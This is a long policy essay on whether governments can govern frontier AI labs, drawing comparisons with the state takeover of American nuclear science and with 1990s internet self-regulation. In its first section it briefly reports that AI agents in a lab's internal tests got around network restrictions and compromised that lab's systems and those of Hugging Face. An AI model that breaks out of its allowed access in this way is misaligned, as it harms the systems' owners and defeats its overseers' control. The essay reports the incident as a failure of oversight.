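# Can governments govern an AI race led by companies? Public authority, self-regulation and the power to withhold a model

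## Who decides what happens in frontier AI, and what would it mean for the public to decide?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Such a model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from an enormous number of numerical settings (its weights). During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the program predicts text, writes code or completes tasks well. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract or look for a flaw in software. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) for more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

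A few AI companies, or labs, do nearly all of this work. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. These companies decide what to train, how to test it and whether to release it. People disagree about whether public institutions can govern them, or whether the companies' own rules are replacing state authority. A public institution gets its authority from law and answers to an electorate, a legislature or a court. State authority is the legal power to command, inspect, forbid and punish, whether or not anyone uses it.

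### The life of a model, decision by decision

The first decision is how much compute to buy, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house and power them. A company's executives decide how much they want, and its board and investors agree to pay. Google owns a vast stock of chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Commitments of that size set the scale of later models well before those models are built.

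The company's researchers then train the model, choosing the data, the size of the network and the behaviour to reinforce. Outsiders learn little about these choices. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025, and developers withheld the training code for 80 of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models.

The company also tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Many labs have published a safety framework, a document stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The lab writes the framework, picks the tests and decides what to do about a bad result. Independent evaluators test models or audit safeguards with whatever access the lab grants them. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the United States government has arrangements to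 examine frontier models before release, but that companies take part voluntarily and the benchmarking process is secret.

A company can use a model on its own code and research long before any customer has access. This internal use is easy to overlook because the public doesn't see it, but it can harm outsiders even without a product launch. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls AI systems, reports that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and of those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

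Developers choose among several forms of access when they release a model. They offered 45 of the 95 models through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model while its weights stay on servers the company controls. Other developers published the weights for anyone to download. A company can also withhold a finished model, either by not releasing it or by releasing it only to parties it selects, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

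How a company releases a model determines whether anyone can decide to withdraw it later. The company can cut off an API whenever it likes, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

European Union law now requires developers of the most powerful models to conduct risk assessments and make disclosures, and California law requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols. But companies still make the basic choices about what to build and when to release it.

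### Why the choices sit in private hands

The plainest reason is money. Five American companies expect to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*): $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. By comparison, the United States will spend roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year. The $828 billion uses the top of each company's range and includes all capital spending, so the AI share is smaller, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) leaves out SpaceX and puts the total for the other four at $720–740 billion. Their spending in the third quarter was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier.

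The United States government has put far less money into AI than private investors have. Stanford HAI estimates that it spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 alone, fourteen times as much. China's AI industry is less clearly in private hands, so comparing private investment alone is misleading. Private investment there was only $12.4 billion in 2025, but government guidance funds, which invest both for profit and for the state's strategic aims, had put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms by 2023, according to Stanford HAI.

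Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone held about a quarter. Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), though that figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Governments own or share in some large computing clusters. Stanford HAI counts 85 of these in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America, but private clusters still make up most of the capacity.

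Some of the most important frontier labs rent computing power from other companies, including direct competitors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading labs together probably used less than half.

Companies dominate the output of AI research as much as the inputs. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one. Epoch AI selects the list by hand, so it is a sample of important models, not a complete count. As late as the 2000s, a university group could do leading research with the equipment it had, but it no longer can.

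Investors also have a say in what happens in frontier AI. Four of the five big spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly over worries about this spending. If investors stopped funding the data centres, the build-out would slow. But they would base that decision on whether the data centres will earn a return, not on whether a model is safe to release.

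### What makes it a race

Each lab gains by being ahead and fears falling behind. The leaders are close together. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1.58 million. The margins of error were so wide that either could have been ahead. OpenAI's total had grown about seventeenfold in two years.

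In September 2026 the heads of the largest labs said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this claim and reason that a company can slow only its own work. If one lab pauses while the others carry on, it may lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it also suits a company that would rather not stop. Companies could no longer use it as an excuse if a government could slow all the labs at once.

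The same reasoning applies between countries. Quartz, citing Stanford HAI's figures, reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, and that the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025. One performance score can't settle who is ahead overall, and the American advantage in compute is far larger. Still, a narrow gap makes slowing down look risky. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow its pace, but wrote that a perceived need to keep a lead over China limits how far democracies can do so. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) observes that states outside the European Union have also been wary of new AI laws, for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere.

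### What it means to govern

Governing an activity means setting binding rules for it, checking that people comply, and being able to stop it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no penalty for breaking it, so it is not a binding rule. An inspector who can only publish a critical report cannot stop the activity.

Rosenbacke and colleagues set a stricter test for control. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. They find frontier AI poorly set up to meet this standard. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, while evaluators can only examine the systems and give warnings, and governments can regulate only within their own borders.

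Governing can take many forms, and the state's part in it varies a great deal.

| Form | Who makes and enforces the rules | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The industry or firm does both | In the days before an American central bank, New York's banks submitted to inspections by their own clearing house, which could expel them |
| Co-regulation | Industry drafts or applies rules under a legal duty that a public body can enforce | The American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft |
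| Licensing | The state does both, and nobody may operate without its permission | A bank supervisor can withdraw a bank's licence |
| State ownership | The state runs the activity itself | The United States government built the first atomic bombs |

In each case in the table, what matters is who can refuse a firm and whether that person depends on the firm. The cases are not ranked by strictness. Although the clearing house was a private club, it could suspend or expel a member, which is more than any outside evaluator can do to an AI lab today. The Boeing arrangement was backed by law, but two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

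Frontier AI governance began with self-regulation and has moved some way towards co-regulation, most clearly in the European Union, where a voluntary code of practice guides companies on how to meet their legal duties.

### Having power, using it and answering for it

People arguing about whether "the state" can govern AI often conflate three questions: whether states have the power, whether they use it, and whether they answer to the public for how they use it.

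Chesterman's often-cited argument is that states still matter, but their authority "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that matter most". Private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. He illustrates this with the Global Digital Compact, which the members of the United Nations adopted in 2024. In it, states committed to keeping their digital legislation in line with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

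His earlier essay went further, describing economic and political power shifting away from governments and comparing the technology giants to the East India Company, which once had its own army. But that company is also an example of a government taking power from a corporation, since Parliament ended its rule over India in 1858.

Chesterman acknowledges, however, that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. Few suppliers control some of these inputs, so a state can use them as chokepoints to constrain everyone who needs them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and American export controls on chips already limit who can build frontier systems. States can also exercise power over the firms directly. California alone received $218 billion of American private AI investment in 2025, according to The Next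 Web (2026), and the concentration that makes a few companies so powerful also places them under the jurisdiction of a few governments. His claim therefore fits most states very well but the United States less well, because a government with no large lab, chip maker or cloud company on its territory has much less to command.

Governments do not always use the powers they have. China broke up technology companies between 2020 and 2023, at a cost of trillions of dollars in share value, and Chesterman doubts that Washington or Brussels would accept such losses. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the export of some models' weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce them. In banking, the Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concern about the bank for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers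 before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

A state can also use its power forcefully without answering to anyone. No electorate could vote on the Chinese break-ups, for example. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind or seriously affect others. It is separate from the power to make those decisions and from whether they turn out well. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a related distinction between answerability, the duty to explain a decision, and accountability, which exists only if the explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty. Secret government tests of AI models do poorly on both, because voters can't judge results they never see. Congressional hearings are at least public, but industry is now the largest group among witnesses on AI. By Stanford HAI's count, 37 per cent of the 102 AI-related witnesses in 2025 came from industry and 15 per cent from academia.

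## Why was nuclear science run by the state, and frontier AI by companies?

People who want public control of frontier AI can point to an earlier case in which a government took charge of a dangerous new technology. In 1946 the United States Congress made the government the owner of all the nuclear fuel in the country and of almost every plant that could produce it, and it shut private companies out of the business for eight years. At first, though, physicists tried to regulate themselves, and for more than a year the government was content to let them.

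### The physicists' pact

Nuclear fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split further nuclei, the chain reaction sustains itself and can drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, years before anyone knew that uranium could split. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on letters and interviews, Szilard acted on his fears in 1935 by proposing that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

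News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard took his idea to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought they should assume the worst and prepare for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. But in Weart's summary of the letter, Szilard wrote only that some restriction might be needed, and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on one. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and they published their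 finding that fission does release neutrons.

By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, talked Fermi into asking the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers, and they worked out a plan for other physicists. Authors would still submit papers to journals, which would record the date so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, agreed despite his doubts. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper, also joined, which left only the French to agree.

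Joliot refused in early April. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's own account of the bomb project, attributes this to a single letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans joined. Weart, who draws on the cables and the French team's recollections, gives a fuller and more convincing explanation. Joliot believed in open science. His team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees of little standing. They also feared losing the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. An inaccurate American press report had led them to think that the main facts were already public.

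The French laboratory's refusal was enough to end the pact. On 22 April the laboratory published its estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist warned his government, three German scientists wrote to theirs, and officially supported research followed in both countries.

A similar scheme worked a year later. Szilard had asked a small government committee on uranium to deal with secrecy, and the only response he got, in April 1940, was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. Columbia withheld its finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and could therefore be used to slow them down in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption later that year and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had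 enough of. In June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Protests about their paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject, although it had no legal power.

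The war explains much of the change. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. But Breit also had an easier job than Szilard. The 1939 pact required rival laboratories in several countries to trust one another, while Breit needed only a handful of editors in one country, and the British, French and German scientists had already stopped publishing. Even so, secrecy could only delay the Germans. They could still measure carbon themselves, and the withheld result mattered as much as it did only because they made a mistake.

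### From $6,000 to a public monopoly

The government first funded the work in February 1940, with $6,000. By November 1941 it had approved sixteen projects totalling about $300,000, according to the Smyth Report, while one wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million. Encouraging reports from British and American scientists then persuaded President Roosevelt to expand the programme. The Army took it over in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, spent about $2 billion, and built the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

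American officials then tried to put atomic energy under international control. Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, oversaw a report in March 1946 that proposed an international authority to own or manage the dangerous stages, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. Countries could do the safer work themselves. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an altered version to the United Nations in June, adding punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs before controls began, while the Americans wanted the controls first, and the talks ended without agreement. Chesterman describes the wider effort to hand atomic energy to international organisations as a failure that still resulted in a more modest kind of oversight.

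The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission became the owner of all fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. It also became the sole owner of the plants that produced this material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

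Congress treated knowledge almost as strictly. All information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power was secret "restricted data" unless the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Seven years earlier, Szilard had failed to persuade a French laboratory to delay a paper.

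The monopoly on civilian use lasted until 1954. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, finds that Congress opened the field to companies mostly because officials feared falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, and much less because the country needed the electricity. One member of the Commission had warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". Fear of a race had also helped to bring the state into nuclear science.

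The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* provided for commercial licences and called for "widespread participation" in peaceful uses. A power company could own its reactor, but the government kept title to the fuel, so the company had to borrow it.

The new law left the Commission responsible for building weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within thirty miles of Detroit. The Commission's expert safety committee reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there, but the Commission granted the construction permit anyway. Walker concludes that the agency put its military and promotional work ahead of regulation, which gradually eroded public confidence in the agency.

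The United States did not separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion until 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission traces its founding to widespread criticism that its predecessor had a conflict of interest. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that President Ford signed the law that October and that two new agencies began work in January 1975. One was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the other was a research and development agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Plant operators later set up their own self-policing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

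### How AI research moved into companies

AI research also began largely on public money. Chesterman writes that the machine-learning models behind systems like ChatGPT started in publicly funded universities. That is true of neural networks in general, but researchers at Google developed the transformer, the design ChatGPT uses, and published it in 2017 for anyone to use. Nobody in government asked them to hold it back, and OpenAI built its models on it.

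Companies had reasons to want AI research long before anyone spoke of frontier AI. They could use better image recognition, translation and ranking in products they already sold, and they had the data, computers and money to do the work. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their start-up the next year.

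Chesterman collects figures on how AI research moved into industry. In 2021 the United States government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent that much on one subsidiary, DeepMind. The share of new AI doctorate holders who go to work in industry has risen from roughly a fifth about twenty years ago to around 70 per cent. Since 2006, the number of AI research posts has grown eightfold in industry but hardly at all in universities. Computing power also shifted to industry, whose models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than those of universities, measured by their number of adjustable settings.

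By 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford HAI tracked, and its share was still about 92 per cent in 2025. So companies already dominated model development before chatbots earned much money. They paid for the early work with income from advertising and other businesses, or with money from investors who expected a large return later.

### Why the two technologies ended up in different hands

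| | American nuclear science, 1940–1954 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The federal government, after a period when universities did most of the work on small budgets | Public funders for much of the early research, then companies and their investors |
| First customer | The Army | Technology companies themselves, then other businesses and the public |
| Scarce physical inputs | Uranium, and plants to enrich it or make plutonium | Advanced chips, and data centres with enough electricity |
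| Ease of copying | Designs can spread, but every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone who has the weights can copy the complete model at almost no cost |
| Civilian revenue | Practically none | Sales to consumers and businesses early on |

Control of each technology depended mostly on its first customer and its civilian revenue. Only a government could buy an atomic bomb, and no investor would have funded one.

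Events after 1954 support this. Congress had invited companies in, but they hesitated. The Commission offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidise further research and waive its fuel-use charges for seven years. By August 1955 only five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for a nuclear plant. In 1957 a management association concluded that, for another decade, the industry probably wouldn't attract anyone looking for quick profits. Some members of Congress wanted the government to build six pilot plants itself, and their bill narrowly failed. With no profit in sight, the state had to coax companies in or do the work itself, whereas AI companies have needed no coaxing.

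Scarce inputs only partly explain the difference, because both nuclear science and frontier AI depend on them. Scarcity made state control of nuclear material practical once the government wanted it, but it doesn't make a government want control.

Timing also mattered, because Congress claimed the fissile material when hardly anyone outside the government had any, and it promised fair compensation to those who did. A government that tried the same with frontier AI today would have to buy or seize some of the most valuable assets in the world economy. Existing proposals for a state-run AI project would have to start with those assets in private hands.

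### State control was not democratic control

During the war, Roosevelt confined discussion of general nuclear policy to six people: himself, the Vice-President, the Secretary of War, the Army's Chief of Staff and two scientific administrators. Voters had elected only the first two. The war may excuse that, but the habit of secrecy lasted well into the civilian period.

In late 1970 and early 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission ran tests in Idaho on the emergency cooling that was supposed to stop a reactor's core from melting if it lost its water. Researchers heated a small simulated core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The test did not prove that real reactors would fail, because the simulated core was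 nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and its water channels were quite different. But no one had predicted the result, which cast doubt on engineers' methods for predicting what would happen in an accident.

Walker says the Commission tried to keep the tests quiet and even withheld information about them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Its reasons were commercial and political, not military. Utilities were pressing for faster licences, the Commission's chairman was asking President Nixon to back a new type of reactor, and news of the tests would have helped opponents of nuclear power. The Commission had already been moving money from safety research on existing reactors to the new type. Walker records no injury as a result. The harm was that citizens and their representatives could not weigh a known doubt about safety while eleven plants were running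 and the Commission was considering licences for more. Officials running a public programme had the same motive to hide a bad test as a company with a product to launch.

The state controlled nuclear science but hired universities and companies to do much of the work. Before Pearl Harbor, the government signed research contracts with universities and with the Standard Oil Development Company. During the war, DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, and Union Carbide operated a uranium enrichment plant. After the war, Congress let the Commission keep using contractors in government-owned plants. The contractors had to accept frequent inspections, follow the Commission's safety and security rules, and get permission before subcontracting.

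DuPont was a private firm, as frontier labs are, but it built what its only customer, the government, ordered, in a plant the government owned. OpenAI and Google choose what to train and whom to sell it to. A government that wanted nuclear-style control of AI could keep the companies' engineers, but it would need to own the facilities or have a contract or law that let it inspect them and stop the work.

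### Which nuclear controls would work for AI

Chips and data centres are the best candidates for regulation because they are expensive physical objects that an outsider can count. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that chip supply is more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters agree to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. The largest sites would also be hard to hide, because a leading training run in 2030 could, by his estimate, need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

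Several nuclear controls have close counterparts in his proposals. A regulator could keep a register of advanced chips and audit who holds them, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. It could also inspect data centres, for example by having an auditor send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be working on an unreported training run, and the auditor could discover this without seeing what the chip was computing. Exporting countries could refuse to sell chips to any state without a certified system of regulation, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ties trade in nuclear goods to inspections.

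Nuclear licensing could also carry over to AI. The Atomic Energy Commission issued a permit to build a reactor and then, if the finished plant was safe, a licence to run it. Belfield suggests that AI regulators could eventually approve large training runs before they start, then decide separately whether to allow the model's release. But the Commission let utilities start building before it had settled every safety question, and a regulator finds it harder to refuse a licence once a company has spent its money. AI regulators would face the same difficulty once a lab had finished an expensive training run.

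Chips are an imperfect match for uranium. Enriched uranium has few uses, so a regulator can treat every kilogram as sensitive. Advanced chips also run weather forecasts and drug research, and companies already own millions of them. A government might restrict large concentrations of chips, but it could hardly take ownership of every chip. Belfield also concedes that the case for his scheme would be much weaker if developers found ways to train powerful models with far less computing power or across many small sites. That would be like discovering how to make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium.

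Model weights are a different problem because they are pure information. A spy who stole the design of the Hiroshima bomb still needed enriched uranium, which only a huge industrial plant could make, but someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Running the model takes chips, though far fewer than training it did, and the developer may not notice the theft.

Much of what the Atomic Energy Commission did with uranium would not work with published model weights. The Commission could keep account of fuel because fuel has mass and stays where someone puts it. Congress required it to take back fissionable material from users who broke its safety standards, but no agency could take back published weights.

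The secrecy rule looks more promising, since a legislature could forbid the publication of some model weights as Congress forbade the disclosure of restricted data. Such a law would work only before the weights were published, and only in countries that adopted it, which was Szilard's difficulty with Joliot. It would also require better security than the labs had when Belfield was writing. He cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute. A company at level three can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but it would need level five to stop a capable state. In 2024 no AI company had reached level three.

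## What did governments and technology companies agree in the 1990s?

The internet, like nuclear science, began as a government project. According to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), the U.S. Defense Department's research agency funded the early network and the methods later used to connect separate networks. The National Science Foundation then supported a high-speed network connecting universities and research institutions, and in 1992 Congress allowed that network to carry commercial traffic.

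Between 1996 and 2000, the US government did the opposite of what it had done with uranium by giving up, or choosing not to use, many of the powers it might have had over companies online. The European Union did the same to a lesser extent. People often call the result a bargain in which companies got freedom and the public got growth and responsible conduct, but nobody signed an agreement, and the terms are spread across three laws and two policy papers.

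### Who answers for what users post

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for an anonymous defamatory message on its bulletin board. Prodigy screened its boards, so the court treated it as a publisher. Four years earlier, its rival CompuServe had escaped a similar claim because it didn't review the material. Companies therefore ran more legal risk if they moderated what users posted.

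Congress reversed this in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posts on it, and a service may remove offensive material in good faith without becoming liable for doing so. The state thus gave up most civil lawsuits as a way to hold services responsible for their users' posts, but federal criminal law and intellectual property law still applied. Congress hoped that companies would police their own services in return, but it didn't make the protection conditional on that. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that AOL kept its protection even after a man had told it about defamatory posts. The same act had also made it a crime to send indecent material to children online. The Supreme Court struck that part down in June 1997 but left Section 230 in force.

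Copyright owners got better terms under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A host owes no damages for its users' infringing files if it removes them promptly when the owner complains, cuts off repeat infringers and meets a few other conditions. It doesn't have to look for infringement itself. In return for this protection, Congress expected companies to run a removal system at their own expense, and courts kept the power to issue orders against them.

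The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 applied a similar condition to all kinds of illegal content. A host is not liable for material it doesn't know about, and remains protected if it acts quickly once it does know. Member states gave up the power to make hosts monitor everything or to require a permit to open an online service, but they could still order a company to stop an infringement. The directive did not cover data protection law. It also encouraged trade associations to write codes of conduct.

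### "The private sector should lead"

President Clinton announced the general policy on 1 July 1997, to an audience that RFE/RL (1997) described as mostly computer-industry executives. In *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the White House set out five principles, the first of which was that the private sector should lead. It said governments should encourage self-regulation wherever appropriate and avoid new taxes and unnecessary rules, and it argued that the technology was moving so fast that regulations would probably be outdated before they were enacted. Clinton ordered federal agencies to follow the principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997), and the following year Japan's government endorsed the first principle in a joint statement with the US government.

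The White House left only some areas to industry. It wanted companies to handle privacy and offensive content through self-regulation, filters and rating systems, but it wanted treaties and new legislation for copyright and considered government action against fraud appropriate. On encryption, it favoured systems that would let officials with legal authority recover a user's key. Businesses selling music or software could therefore expect the state to protect their property, while their customers had to rely much more on the businesses' own promises about personal data.

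The government also decided to hand over the internet's naming system, which translates a web address into the number that computers use to find it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wanted a new private, non-profit corporation to take over allocating blocks of numbers, overseeing the central directory servers, deciding when to add new endings like .com, and coordinating other technical settings. NTIA said governments should stay out of managing the system, except for their own country's domain. It expected competition, stability and a board that represented users around the world.

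The policy statement had no legal force. It invited the private sector to form the corporation. Burr, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that by the autumn of 1998 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), newly incorporated in California, had submitted a proposal. The NTIA had set 30 September 2000 as the latest date for ending its oversight, but the government kept a contract over the core functions until 2016. Of the powers the government meant to give up in these years, it kept this one the longest past its own deadline. It needed no regulation to do so, because ICANN depended on the contract.

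### Privacy, where somebody counted

Privacy had the clearest condition of anything the government left to companies. The White House preferred private efforts, but said it would reconsider if they failed to protect people effectively. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency with five members, measured how well those efforts were working.

In its first survey, in 1998, the Federal Trade Commission looked at more than 1,400 websites. In a sample of 674 meant to reflect all American commercial sites, 92 per cent collected personal information but only 14 per cent gave any notice of how they handled it. That October Congress passed a law requiring sites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. The Commission advised waiting before passing a law for adults. A Georgetown University survey the next year found that 66 per cent of sites disclosed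 something about how they handled personal information, and most of the commissioners again recommended waiting.

The jump from 14 to 66 per cent overstates the industry's progress, because the 1998 sample covered commercial sites in general, while the Georgetown sample came from heavily visited ones. Among the most popular sites, which make a fairer comparison, the share rose from 71 to 93 per cent, and then to 100 per cent in 2000.

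The third survey, reported in the Federal Trade Commission's *Privacy Online* (2000), was the most careful. Staff drew a random sample of 335 sites from a list of those with at least 39,000 visitors a month, and added 91 of the 100 busiest. One team recorded what data each site collected and printed every privacy statement it could find. Another checked whether outside companies were placing cookies, small files that can track a visitor. A third read the statements and scored them against four principles: notice of what the site does with data, choice about further uses, access to one's own records, and security.

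| Practice in early 2000 | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Posts any privacy statement | 88% | 100% |
| Posts a full privacy policy | 62% | 97% |
| Notice | 55% | 89% |
| Choice | 50% | 67% |
| Access | 43% | 83% |
| Security | 55% | 74% |
| All four principles, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Displays a privacy seal | 8% | 45% |

(The figures for the four principles count only sites that collected information identifying a person, which was nearly all of them.)

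The first row means little by itself, since a site could qualify with one line saying that its order form was secure. Staff also found policies that contradicted themselves. One site promised not to sell or rent user information to anyone, then listed the business partners, sponsors and others who might receive it. Some companies asked for "consent" with a box they had already ticked.

The seals were the industry's main attempt at enforcement. A company that wanted one had to follow the programme's rules and submit to monitoring. The largest programme, TRUSTe, had grown from about 500 sites to more than 1,200 in a year, but few sites in the random sample displayed any seal.

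In May 2000 the Commission voted 3–2 to send Congress a report asking for a law that would require all consumer sites that collected personal information to follow the four principles. An agency would write the detailed rules, and the seal programmes would continue alongside them. The Commission could already punish a company for deception if it broke a published promise. It had done so with GeoCities, which settled charges that it had misrepresented why it was collecting personal information. But the Commission generally couldn't make a company promise anything, so a firm that published a detailed privacy policy was easier to punish than one that published none.

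The two commissioners who objected did so for different reasons. Swindle (2000), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and complained that it contained no estimate of what a law would cost. He also showed that the majority had wrongly compared its 20 per cent for all four principles with the Georgetown survey's 10 per cent, although the new test was harder. On the closest like-for-like scoring he could find, the share had risen from 10 to 25 per cent in the random samples and from 22 to 57 per cent among the busiest sites. He was right about the trend, although on his own figures three-quarters of the random sample still fell short.

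Thomas Leary agreed that a law was needed, but he wanted it to require only clear notice and to cover shops as well as websites. His statement, which the Federal Trade Commission (2000) published, raised a problem for both sides. The survey counted policies but could not show what they did for consumers, and it did not test whether sites kept their data secure. Leary thought that informed customers could discipline most companies, but he accepted that privacy differs from an ordinary purchase. Someone who regrets buying a product usually loses only what they paid, while personal information can't be brought back once it has spread.

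Most members of the Senate Commerce Committee seemed interested in at least a notice requirement when they discussed the report that month, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*. The discussion did not lead to a general privacy law. In October 2001 Timothy Muris, whom the new president had appointed FTC chairman that year, said it was "too soon" to conclude that anyone could write workable legislation. The Federal Trade Commission (2001) announced instead that it would increase its privacy resources by 50 per cent and enforce existing law.

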